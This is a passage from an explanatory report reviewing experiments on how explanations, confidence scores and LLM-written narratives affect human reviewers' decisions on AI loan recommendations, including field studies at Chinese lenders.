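| Model's advice | Refuse; confidence 40%; accuracy 83% | How good is the model in general? |
| Similar cases | The model would refuse two of the three most similar past applicants and approve the other | Does the model treat similar people alike? |
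| Shapley contributions | Compared with someone at 30% utilisation with no missed payments and five years in the job: missed payments +1.2, employment −0.25, utilisation 0 (in log-odds) | What drove the score? |
| Rule | At least 30% utilisation, two or more missed payments and no more than ten years in the job: refuse | When does the model give this answer? |
| Counterfactuals | Approve with one missed payment, or 20% utilisation, or 13 years in the job | What would change the recommendation? |

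Suppose the applicant says that one payment failed because the bank cancelled a direct debit by mistake. The counterfactual screen shows at once that this is worth checking, since the model would approve the same person with one missed payment. On the Shapley screen, the reviewer has to work out that half of the +1.2 would be enough to reverse the recommendation. The rule no longer applies with one missed payment, but it doesn't show what the model would recommend instead.

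None of the screens can confirm the applicant's story, and they give little help in judging whether the score is reliable for that applicant.

### Eight loans, three wrong recommendations

Cau and Spano recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned about 48 to each screen. Most knew little about approving loans, rating their experience at 1.83 out of 5 on average. They practised on eight applications, seeing the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without feedback. They earned £2.70 plus 12p for each correct decision in the second set.

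The applications came from a public dataset of 614 loan requests. Participants' answers counted as correct if they matched the recorded outcome, accept or reject, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants could recognise borrowers who would repay.

Participants were shown that the model was right on 83% of its test data. However, Cau and Spano chose the eight loans so that the model was right on only five. Averaged over the groups that saw advice, participants followed 69% of the right recommendations and 77% of the wrong ones. They decided 52% of the loans correctly, while someone who always followed the model would have decided 62.5% correctly.

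Cau and Spano predicted that Shapley contributions would produce the most accurate decisions. The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with Shapley contributions as in the baseline without advice, and 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals. Someone who would get half the loans right without advice would get 58% or 60% right with these explanations. But neither result (p = 0.035 and p = 0.015) met the significance threshold of 0.01, which Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between pairs of screens found no differences either. With so few people per screen, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement, and it gives little reason to prefer one of these two formats.

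In a follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano tested whether the effect depended on the model being right. They conclude that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but may sometimes confuse people when the model is already correct. Their figures also allow a more favourable interpretation. If wrong recommendations are the reference category, as the labels suggest, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. A lender would want this pattern, but it is based on three wrong recommendations and is one of many comparisons made after the main tests, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

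Participants found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than Shapley contributions. As with the FCA's decision rule, asking people which explanation they understood would have been a poor way to choose one. Any benefit from the counterfactuals is unlikely to be due to their screen layout, because the similar cases appeared in an almost identical table and had no measurable effect.

### How participants used the model's confidence

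High confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. Participants' odds of following a recommendation were 3.4 times as high when the stated confidence was high (68% to 85%) as when it was low (9% to 43%). They also found the high-confidence decisions easier. The table gives the share of recommendations they followed.

| Stated confidence | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% (two loans) | 79% (two loans) |
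| Low | 57% (three loans) | 72% (one loan) |

Following the model when it was confident and questioning it when it was unsure was a mistake here, although it seems sensible. The high-confidence recommendations were right on two loans out of four, and the low-confidence ones on three out of four. Someone who followed every high-confidence recommendation and rejected every low-confidence one would have decided only three of the eight loans correctly.

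This resulted from how Cau and Spano selected the loans, so it isn't evidence that confident models are usually less accurate. The experiment does show that people use a confidence figure even when it doesn't indicate whether the model is right. A lender should check its own confidence figures against past outcomes before displaying them.

The number was also easy to misread as the model's chance of being right. With only two possible answers, if a recommendation had a 9% chance of being right, the opposite one would be better. Cau and Spano got the figure by rescaling a measure of the model's uncertainty to run from 0 to 100. They tried several standard methods of calibrating the model's probabilities, but these brought no real improvement, so they kept the original model.

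A reviewer of credit decisions could also easily misread "refuse, 85% confident" as an 85% chance of default. If the 11.4% estimate is accurate, nearly nine in ten applicants like this one would repay, but the lender's policy is still to refuse them. Showing the probability of default beside the cutoff would be clearer, along with a record of how similar estimates turned out, such as "of 500 past borrowers scored between 10% and 13%, 58 defaulted".

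### People who enjoy thinking hard

Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They expected people who scored high to benefit more from explanations. They split participants at the median score on a six-item questionnaire, but the two halves didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. Using the full range of scores instead of two groups gave the same result.

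Both halves ranked the loan details as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the information about the model's advice. Cau and Spano had expected people with a low need for cognition to put the advice ahead of the explanation. The model's stated confidence seemed to matter more than personality here too, because participants ranked the advice above the explanation when that confidence was high. The experiment therefore gives lenders no reason to tailor screens to need for cognition, though it may have been too small to detect modest differences.

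### An assistant that answers questions

A fixed explanation screen can answer only the questions its designer expected. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people do better when they can ask for the explanation they want. They recruited 306 people on Prolific and used the same public dataset of loan requests. Participants decided each of ten loans alone, then saw the model's recommendation, which was correct for seven of the ten, and could change their answer.

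One group saw only the recommendation. A second had a dashboard with tabs for five kinds of explanation:

- Shapley contributions
- the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- the path through a decision tree
- a chart of how one input generally affects predictions
- a what-if tool that reran the model on an altered application.

A third group got the same explanations from a guided chat, where they picked questions by clicking buttons. A fourth group used the same chat, but it also related the explanations to the three factors each participant had named as most important in their first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4. The assistant chose from the five tools and wrote up the results.

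| Screen | Accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 34 minutes |
| Guided chat | 67% | 90% | 87% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about the participant's own factors | 64% | 85% | 85% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 87% | 93% | 62 minutes |

The two columns on following advice are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and agreement, so they may be off by a point or two. They show that people given explanations followed more of the right advice and more of the wrong advice. In the guided chat group, the share of right advice followed was 14 points higher than with the recommendation alone, and the share of wrong advice followed was 17 points higher. Accuracy still rose by five points because seven recommendations were right and only three were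 wrong. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, and every group scored below the 70% they would have got by always following the model.

Participants answered before seeing the advice, so He and colleagues could see when it changed someone's mind. When the model was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chat. The guided chat helped participants who had started with the wrong answer when the model was right. They switched 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the group without explanations.

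The paper's tests found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the conversational interface and the dashboard, although its abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with the conversational interface. People with the dashboard or one of the button-based chats rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only recommendations, but they didn't rate it as significantly more reliable or report more trust in it overall.

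He and colleagues also compared the three factors that participants said influenced them most with the model's own ranking of inputs. The match was worst in the GPT-4 group. They treat a close match as a sign of understanding, though a participant could understand the model and still choose to weigh the factors differently. For a reviewer meant to catch the model's mistakes, a close match might even be a bad sign.

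The proposed explanation for the overreliance is an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Participants who found the explanations more useful, or trusted the system more, were also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. That fits the theory, but the experiment did not measure the illusion directly.

Tiredness could have contributed. Participants in the chat groups had to view at least two explanations for each loan. The study paid £4 for an expected 30 minutes, but the GPT-4 group took an average of 62, and some participants may have accepted the advice to finish sooner. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to the original experiment, so comparisons with it are less certain.

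All five tools explained the model, but none could check the data against a document. In the direct debit example, an assistant like this could show the reviewer how one missed payment would affect the recommendation, but it could not find out whether the bank had made a mistake. A lender that wants a chat assistant to improve decisions should probably connect it to the file's source records first.

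### What people who work in finance preferred

Most participants in these experiments had never approved a loan. *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis, 2026) reports the preferences of six people who already used decision-support systems at work, three in business credit and three in car insurance fraud. They ranked up to five designs for each of four formats: feature importance, counterfactuals, rules and similar cases. Compliance officers, developers and consultants later ranked the designs in a workshop.

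The six users preferred short, visual explanations, such as a small set of rules or a chart showing the applicant's risk beside similar cases. The workshop participants often favoured more complete and technical versions. One request from the user interviews was for neutral colours on values that did not indicate risk, since green might suggest that the whole application should be approved.

Three people per field is too few to establish what loan officers generally want. Even within business credit, one participant ranked a counterfactual design first and another ranked it fourth. Participants also ranked designs only within each format, so their rankings can't show whether a good rule is better than a good counterfactual.

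The evaluation used rankings, questionnaires and discussion, and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Yet Maathuis reports that seven experts, scoring possible requirements from 0 to 2, gave 1.7 to encouraging users to take action such as verifying information, 1.5 to reducing overreliance and 1.3 to being compact. Designers can use the finding that users liked brevity, but a lender would still have to test the two requirements the experts scored higher by watching people make decisions.

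### Predicted profits and losses

An earlier pilot tested explanations that show how much money a lender can expect to make or lose, a format lenders might find attractive. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people, who did not need lending expertise to take part, to decide on 12 loans from Lending Club. The model was right on eight of the loans. One group saw only the model's recommendation, another also saw the predicted financial result of lending and of not lending, and a third saw how important each input was to the model overall.

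Participants followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations when they saw predicted results, compared with 62.0% when they saw no explanation and 62.5% when they saw the importance of the inputs. With about 40 people per group, this difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

The effect seemed to come from predicted losses. When the model predicted that a loan would lose money, participants who saw the prediction followed the recommendation 80.6% of the time. The rate was 70.7% with no explanation and 68.4% with the importance of the inputs. The p-value was 0.08, so differences at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if what participants saw had no effect. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this result because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

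Accuracy was about 66% in all three groups. People who saw predicted results caught fewer wrong recommendations but followed slightly more right ones, and the two effects cancelled out. The pilot is a reason to test a profit figure before giving it to reviewers, but it is too small to show that the figure does harm.

### Why the results conflict

The three experiments look similar, but they differ in ways that could change the result.

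| | Cau and Spano | He and colleagues | Jakubik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 5 of 8 loans | 7 of 10 | 8 of 12 |
| Participants decided before seeing advice | No | Yes | No |
| Bonus per correct decision | 12p | 5p | 4 cents |
| Followed right advice | 69% | 76% to 90% | 82% |
| Followed wrong advice | 77% | 70% to 93% | 65% |

Jakubik and colleagues found that people could partly distinguish right advice from wrong, but participants in Cau and Spano's experiment followed wrong advice more often than right advice. The choice of loans probably explains much of this difference. Most of the gap in Cau and Spano's experiment comes from one loan, which the model correctly recommended refusing, with low confidence. Only 44% of participants agreed. Excluding that loan, participants followed 76% of the right advice and 77% of the wrong advice.

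The accuracy of the model also affects how helpful an explanation appears. Suppose an explanation makes people follow all advice ten percentage points more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rises by 2.5 points if the model is right on 62.5% of loans, by 4 points if it is right on 70%, and by 8 points if it is right on 90%. An experiment with a very accurate model could therefore make an explanation look useful even if it only makes people follow advice more often.

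Inexperienced participants may have had good reason to defer to the model. In a pilot for the experiment by He and colleagues, 20 people without advice judged about 60% of the loans correctly. People with that accuracy would do better to follow a model that is right 70% of the time, unless they can tell which recommendations are wrong. The explanations did not enable participants to do that, but a reviewer who can recognise an implausible income or an unusual business might use the same explanations more effectively.

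The bonuses gave participants little reason to work harder. Those with the GPT-4 chat spent about 40 minutes longer than those with only the recommendation, for a maximum bonus of 50p. Participants in all three experiments also earned the same for a correct refusal as for a correct approval. Bad loans usually cost lenders more than refusing good ones, so lenders would want reviewers to be especially careful about approvals.

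Only He and colleagues asked participants to decide before seeing the advice, so only they could distinguish people the advice persuaded from people who would have agreed anyway. But they had no group that saw the advice immediately, so their results can't show whether deciding first helped, as it did in the apartment-price experiments. Even after deciding first, people who had reached the right answer gave it up more often when the model's wrong advice came with explanations.

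## Experiments with real loans

In two field experiments, professional loan evaluators received an algorithm's explanations and decided on real applications. In both, evaluators working with the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone, which no group in the three online loan experiments did. But the explanations helped only under some conditions, and other research suggests that many people would not open them if given the choice.

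### Explanations need information to work on

For *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The company is a microlending platform operating in China, according to *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025), an article from Lu's university. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant, whether they worked with the machine, and whether they saw explanations of its output.

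Evaluators who had either a large volume of information or explanations, but not both, did not improve on the machine's decisions. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the machine decided by itself.

Lu and Zhang attribute this to "active rethinking". They found that evaluators connected newly available facts with others they had overlooked, and that doing so could correct the machine's mistakes. The rethinking also narrowed gender gaps.

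A hypothetical case shows why evaluators might need both an explanation and more data. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan and gives irregular income as the main reason. An evaluator can't tell from the application form alone whether the irregularity matters, but two years of sales records could show that income peaks before every New Year holiday and that the shopkeeper repaid earlier loans right after those peaks. Without the explanation, the evaluator might never have looked at the timing of the sales.

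Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested the same two factors in four scenarios, with limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, and the margin varied by scenario.

The two papers may not be independent evidence. Lu and Zhang worked on both, and both experiments varied the amount of information and access to explanations. Neither abstract names the lender, so the results could come from the same company or from overlapping sets of applications. Counting the papers as one line of research is safer than counting them as an experiment and its replication. The abstracts report the direction of the effects but not the number of applications or the size of the change in defaults, so a lender can't use them to estimate what such a screen would be worth.

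### How overrides become better targeted

In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview about the disagreement experiment, Lu says the improvement came from a fairly small set of cases in which the algorithm was wrong and an evaluator corrected it. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it.

The rationale seems to have helped evaluators find those cases. Suppose the algorithm recommends refusing a loan and highlights three factors: five recent loan applications, a short credit history and a steady monthly income.

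1. The evaluator notices that the factors don't fit together, because a steady income should count in the applicant's favour.
2. The evaluator goes back to the file to find out why, and discovers that the five "applications" were quotes for a single loan.
3. The evaluator overrides the refusal. If the file had instead shown that the income was from a contract about to end, the refusal would have stood.
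4. On files where the highlighted factors make sense together, the evaluator follows the recommendation as before.

Wang and colleagues call the conflict among the highlighted factors "algorithm self-contradiction". They found that it prompted evaluators to disagree with the algorithm and helped them do so at the right time. Evaluators also disagreed because they generally made decisions differently from the algorithm, but those differences did not add value. The evaluators' return to the file is the least documented part of this account, though it fits the rethinking that Lu and Zhang describe.

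Showing the rationale did not substantially raise the rate of disagreement. It made the overrides more selective. The following table uses invented numbers for 1,000 applications, with an algorithm that is right on 900 of them:

| | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 60 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Rationale shown | 62 | 45 | 17 | 928 |
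| Rationale shown, evaluators pushed to disagree | 200 | 70 | 130 | 840 |

A manager who tracked only the override rate would see it rise from 6% to 6.2% and conclude that the rationale had no effect. The last row illustrates another finding, that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. A lender that set reviewers an override target could easily lose everything it gained from the explanations.

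An explanation can also look contradictory when the algorithm is right. If longer employment lowers the estimated risk and the baseline applicant has fifteen years in the job, a refusal can correctly list "ten years with current employer" as a factor against the applicant. Most reviewers would suspect a mistake, and one who doesn't know the baseline might override a sound refusal. The mechanism Lu describes therefore depends on an explanation method that produces few false contradictions, or on a screen that shows the baseline value beside the applicant's.

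Experience may explain why evaluators benefited when online participants didn't. To notice that a factor points the wrong way, a person has to know which way it normally points. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments gave professionals and untrained people the same files.

### Wrongful refusals and bad approvals

Lu distinguishes between approving a borrower who later defaults and refusing one who would have repaid. He reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. The gains came from corrections in particular cases where the signals conflicted, so evaluators had not simply become more lenient.

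This is clearly good for applicants. Whether the lender profits is less certain, because an increase in defaults can be too small to detect and still be expensive. If a small loan earns $50 when the borrower repays and loses $500 when the borrower defaults, one extra default cancels the profit from ten repaid loans that an evaluator saved from refusal.

Lu and Zhang report a different outcome, the default rate, which can fall for two reasons. Suppose the machine would approve 100 loans, of which ten default. If evaluators refuse two of the bad borrowers, eight of the remaining 98 loans default, a rate of 8.2%. If they instead approve 25 good borrowers whom the machine would have refused, the same ten loans default out of 125, a rate of 8%. A lower default rate is therefore consistent with Lu's account of fewer wrongful refusals, but by itself it doesn't show which mistake the evaluators corrected.

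To count wrongful refusals, researchers also need to know whether people the algorithm recommended refusing would have repaid. The most direct way is for the lender to approve every application in the experiment, or a random share of those it would normally refuse, and see who repays. A cheaper design is to lend whenever either the evaluator or the algorithm approves. This shows whether applicants repaid when the two disagreed, but not whether those both would have refused would have repaid. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes from similar borrowers. Neither the abstracts nor Lu's interview explains which approach the team took, and the reliability of the claim about wrongful refusals depends on it.

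### What officers add to a recommendation

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender. The records show when loan officers improved on the AI's recommendation and when they made it worse. The study did not test explanations, since every officer received the same kind of AI report.

The lender had relied on officers until 2020 and then on software alone. It brought officers back in mid-2023, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates meant that the model could no longer offset high risk with a high rate. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The lender then assigns the application at random to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision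 and must record the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent more than the model recommended (CNY 161,846 against CNY 126,947), at a lower interest rate (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17). The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans.

Chen and colleagues measured an officer's contribution by comparing the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. Suppose the model recommends CNY 100,000 at 16% and the officer lends CNY 130,000 at 15%. The borrower uses all of it for a year and repays in full. Before the cost of funds, the loan earns CNY 19,500, compared with CNY 16,000 on the model's terms. The officer has added CNY 3,500, or 2.7% of the amount lent.

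Average profit was CNY 13,153 with the officers' decisions and an estimated CNY 12,109 with the model's. But the officers lowered the profit on about 43% of loans. Their effect on profit varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent, and the largest reductions were bigger than the largest increases.

The average gain is weak evidence of whether officers can recognise a bad borrower. When the model had recommended refusal, Chen and colleagues assumed that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that this other loan would have had the same outcome as the real one. The measured gain therefore leaves out any default the model would have avoided by refusing the borrower. It mostly reflects differences in loan terms. Loan amount had the largest effect, since lending more to people who nearly all repay usually raises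 profit.

Nearly all of these borrowers eventually repaid their principal. The lender pursues late payers through visits, pressure on relatives and business contacts, and lawsuits, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. Chen and colleagues had too few real losses to test whether officers affected the chance of default. The same generosity could have very different results for a lender that loses most of a loan when the borrower defaults.

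The sample also leaves out every application that the lender refused, because Chinese privacy law bars the lender from keeping those records. According to the company, officers rarely refused anyone whom the model had approved, so the missing applications are mainly ones that both rejected. Chen and colleagues reason that these can't affect a comparison between officers and the model, since the two agreed. That is fair, but without those applications the study can't count the good applicants whom both turned away. The sample also contains no cases in which an officer stopped a bad loan outright, because it includes only approved loans.

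### Soft information, divided loyalties and tired officers

The variation between loans is more useful than the average for designing a review process. The table converts the estimates to percentage points of the amount lent. Each estimate compares loans in the stated circumstance with other loans.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's comments were among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.37 |
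| Comments discussed business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comments mentioned family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comments explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5% | −1.00 |
| The employee handling the application was in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in loans approved | 41% | −0.70 |
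| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for data the model had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Officer decided in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |

The first five rows concern soft information. One officer commented that a borrower's debts had risen because of renovations to the family home, which were now complete. A model can have data on the debts but not on the completion of the work. On CNY 160,000 of lending, the estimate for family support is about CNY 740, a modest sum for a half-hour meeting.

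The hometown result is probably the most convincing in the table. Officers don't choose their applicants, so whether an officer shares a borrower's hometown is largely chance. The contribution of officers who shared a borrower's hometown was a percentage point lower, which suggests favouritism, even though local knowledge could have made them better judges. By contrast, officers chose what to write in their comments, and some may have written more about family support when they had already decided that a borrower was safe.

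Chen and colleagues interpret the rows on other lenders and requests for data as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better, but they did not measure aversion directly. An officer who asks to see a business permit may distrust the model, or may have noticed something odd in the file. The associations with these requests (t = −1.30) and with business prospects (t = 1.56) were also weak once the analysis included all twelve circumstances together. This evidence does not justify discouraging reviewers from checking source documents. If the screen displayed the figures that the model used, officers would have less reason to ask for them.

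On July 1, 2024, the lender began to evaluate officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of those loans. Comments about business prospects and family support then had a stronger association with profit, while hometown ties and remote areas were less strongly associated with lower profit. Pressure from colleagues' approval counts and signs of algorithm aversion became more strongly associated with lower profit, and signs of fatigue were associated with profit only after the change. The lender changed the policy for everyone at once and separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new incentives may not explain all of these differences.

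Some randomised evidence suggests that discretion helps. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, the practice of suppliers letting business customers pay later. Half of the lenders got more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation, and their credit risk fell more on average than that of the other lenders. The effect was larger for private companies without social media accounts, about which a machine presumably has less information.

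### Avoiding an explanation

In all of this research, the lender or the researchers decided what appeared on the screen. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether people want explanations when seeing them is optional. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender making real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI model and the other rated high risk.

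In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan Chan (2025) registered in advance, participants would either follow the AI and approve one loan or override it and approve both. If a participant's response was selected in a draw, that response alone would determine what the lender did. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific and give half of them a bonus that depended on repayment. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, that bonus was $1, and the other half received a fixed 50 cents.

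About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People with a repayment bonus were more likely than others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem gives the increase in avoidance as 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies that about 54% of people with the bonus avoided the explanation, compared with about 45% of the others.

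Chan included a comparison to check whether participants were skipping the explanations just to save time. Some participants saw descriptions of the borrowers in which an odd or even phone number replaced race and gender. These participants had nothing to discover about discrimination, and the gap between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. The gap also shrank when the researchers presented the explanation as purely financial. Chan concludes that people with money at stake avoided learning that the profitable choice might also be discriminatory.

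Participants had some reason to expect discomfort. Altiorem reports that when an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This 40.6% increase implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three-quarters still followed the AI. Chan describes the AI's recommendation as the one that maximised profit, so participants who overrode it were giving up expected profit for fairness, not making a correction in Lu's sense.

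Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. In another part of the experiment, participants could spend one cent to take a dollar from the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for decision-makers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the recommendation.

A US lender whose model counted race or sex against applicants would violate the ban on credit discrimination, so its validators should find the problem long before a reviewer does. An optional panel on the reviewer's screen is a poor backup, because in the experiment the people with the most to gain from the recommendation were the least inclined to open the panel.

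### The price of explaining an employment gap

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid, and they could buy an explanation. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. The explanation would show whether the gap was the reason.

Participants named the most they would pay. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two-year gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. The gap was therefore harmless, though most people would have assumed that the borrower had lost a job. After learning this, participants named a price again.

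The explanation should have become more valuable. To see why, suppose that the high-risk label is equally likely to result from the employment gap or from heavy debts. Without the news about the certificate, either reason means a 60% chance of default. With it, the chance is still 60% if the label was due to debts, but only 20% if it was due to the gap. A participant who always makes the more likely guess would be right this often:

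| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the certificate | 60% | 60% |
| Knows about the certificate | 60% | 70% |

A participant who doesn't know about the certificate guesses "default" whatever the explanation shows, so the explanation doesn't help. A participant who knows about the certificate but not the reason for the label faces an average default risk of 40%, guesses "repaid" and is right 60% of the time. A participant who knows both guesses "repaid" if the gap caused the label and "default" if the debts did. That is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, an average of 70%.

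Yet participants were willing to pay 25.6% less after they learned about the certificate. They apparently felt they now knew enough about the gap, and did not consider that the label might be unrelated to it. When Chan guided them through the reasoning, the amount they were willing to pay rose by 23.7%.

The guided group's results make it less likely that participants had merely lost interest by the second question. But a tutorial on why an explanation is useful could also have hinted at the answer the researcher hoped for, so the rise may partly reflect a wish to cooperate. Still, according to the abstract, the explanations did improve accuracy when people had this kind of private information.

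A loan officer who has just phoned an applicant is in a similar position. The officer hears a good reason for the employment gap, feels reassured and approves the loan, even though the model's score depended mainly on the applicant's debts. In the numerical example, an officer who did this would be right no more often than one who had never called. Soft information improves the decision when the officer also knows how much the fact being explained affected the score. This resembles Lu and Zhang's result, in which neither extra information nor explanations helped without the other.

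### Explanations on the screen and behind a button

The studies differ in who took part, what they could lose and how the explanation reached them.

| | Decision-makers | What was at stake | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | Evaluators at a microloan company | The company's own loans | Shown or withheld by design |
| Wang and colleagues | Loan evaluators | Real applications | Shown or withheld by design |
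| Chen and colleagues | 24 experienced loan officers | Credit lines averaging about CNY 160,000, and the officers' own pay | Same AI report for everyone |
| Chan, two borrowers | People recruited online | A real loan if the draw selected their response, and a bonus of up to $1 | Optional for most participants |
| Chan, employment gap | People recruited online | Payment for an accurate guess | For sale |

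The field experiments estimate the benefit of having an explanation on the screen. If a lender puts it behind a button, the benefit also depends on who opens it. In the earlier invented example, showing the rationale raised the share of correct decisions by 2.8 percentage points. If reviewers opened it on a random 45% of files, the gain would shrink to about 1.3 points. But reviewers wouldn't choose at random. In the employment-gap experiment, people valued the explanation least when they had the knowledge that made it useful, so the gain could be even smaller.

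Professional reviewers may behave differently from Chan's participants. Their names are on the decisions, and a supervisor can check what they opened. On 18% of loans, the Chinese officers asked for data that the model had already processed. This shows that some will look for more information when they have doubts, although they asked for documents, not the model's reasons. But a loan officer's bonus is usually much larger than a dollar, which makes it more tempting not to look.

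Lenders need not stop rewarding repayment. Chan's bonus increased avoidance of explanations mainly where these might reveal discrimination. At the Chinese lender, soft information became more valuable once default rates counted in officers' evaluations. A lender can keep the incentive and display the main reasons automatically, so that reviewers don't have to choose to see them.

Showing explanations automatically also carries a risk. In one of the online experiments, explanations led participants to follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice. A lender could measure both effects by showing explanations automatically on a random half of its files and putting them behind a button on the rest, then comparing how many planted errors reviewers caught and how many sound recommendations they overturned in each half.

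## Credit explanations written by language models

Most explanations in these experiments were charts, tables or short lists. A large language model, software that generates text, can turn the same material into a paragraph that reads like a colleague's note. Lenders can use one in three ways, and its likely mistakes depend on the information it is given.

| Use | What the language model receives | Typical mistakes |
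|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Attributions that other software has computed, such as Shapley values | Reversing an effect, leaving out the largest factor, adding a cause |
| Inferring reasons | The application and the score, without attributions | Naming factors that often matter in lending but hardly affected this score |
| Drafting a credit memorandum (the written case for or against a loan, mainly in business lending) | Financial statements and other documents | Using the wrong figure, period or definition; reporting information as missing when it is in the file |

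Rewording also passes on any fault in the attributions themselves, such as an unsuitable baseline.

### One reworded explanation that went wrong

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) tested rewording on a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications, about 22% of which ended in default. Their credit model combines four sets of boosted trees with a neural network. They averaged SHAP and LIME attributions for its output and gave the four largest to phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. The prompt marked each factor as increasing or decreasing risk and included the probability of default and the applicant's full profile.

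They scored the resulting text with three checks. Every factor it named had to be among the four supplied (membership), each stated direction had to match the sign of that factor's attribution (direction), and the text had to name the largest factor (coverage).

The audited applicant was a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% probability of default.

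| Factor | Computed effect | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | Lowers risk (−0.072) | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk (−0.057) | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk (−0.009) | Raises risk |

The text failed all three checks. It reversed three of the four effects it named, left out the loan amount, and included age, which was not one of the four factors supplied. A reviewer relying on it would look into the applicant's income and plans and might overlook the obvious problem, a loan as large as a year's income.

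Pratama and Tseng audited a single case, so they could not report error rates by type. Their audit shows that such reversals can happen, but not whether they are more common than omissions. They acknowledge this limit and propose scoring several hundred narratives next.

Their explanation is that phi-2's general beliefs about credit overrode the evidence in the prompt. That could account for the venture and perhaps for age, but not for income. The belief they cite, that high income is good, agrees with the attribution, yet the text gave income as a reason against the applicant. Perhaps phi-2 listed everything it mentioned as a reason for the "high risk" label.

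The prompt was also looser than the paper suggests. The published template does not tell the model to use only the supplied factors. It asks for a comparison with typical cases and a recommendation, and the attributions cannot support either. A stricter prompt and a larger language model might do much better. But no prompt can guarantee a correct output, so checking the finished text is still justified.

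Larger language models can treat social groups unequally in their explanations, which is a less visible problem. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five of these models explain unfavourable decisions, including 100 refusals from the German credit dataset. The models made plausible but false statements when an applicant's data contained certain values. These values were more common in some social groups, so the explanations were less accurate for those groups. When the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex or age, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively.

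Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding protected attributes from the prompt mostly removed the other differences. A lender should therefore leave these attributes out. It can also test for this bias by changing only the stated sex or age and comparing the two explanations.

### Copying a ranking and guessing one

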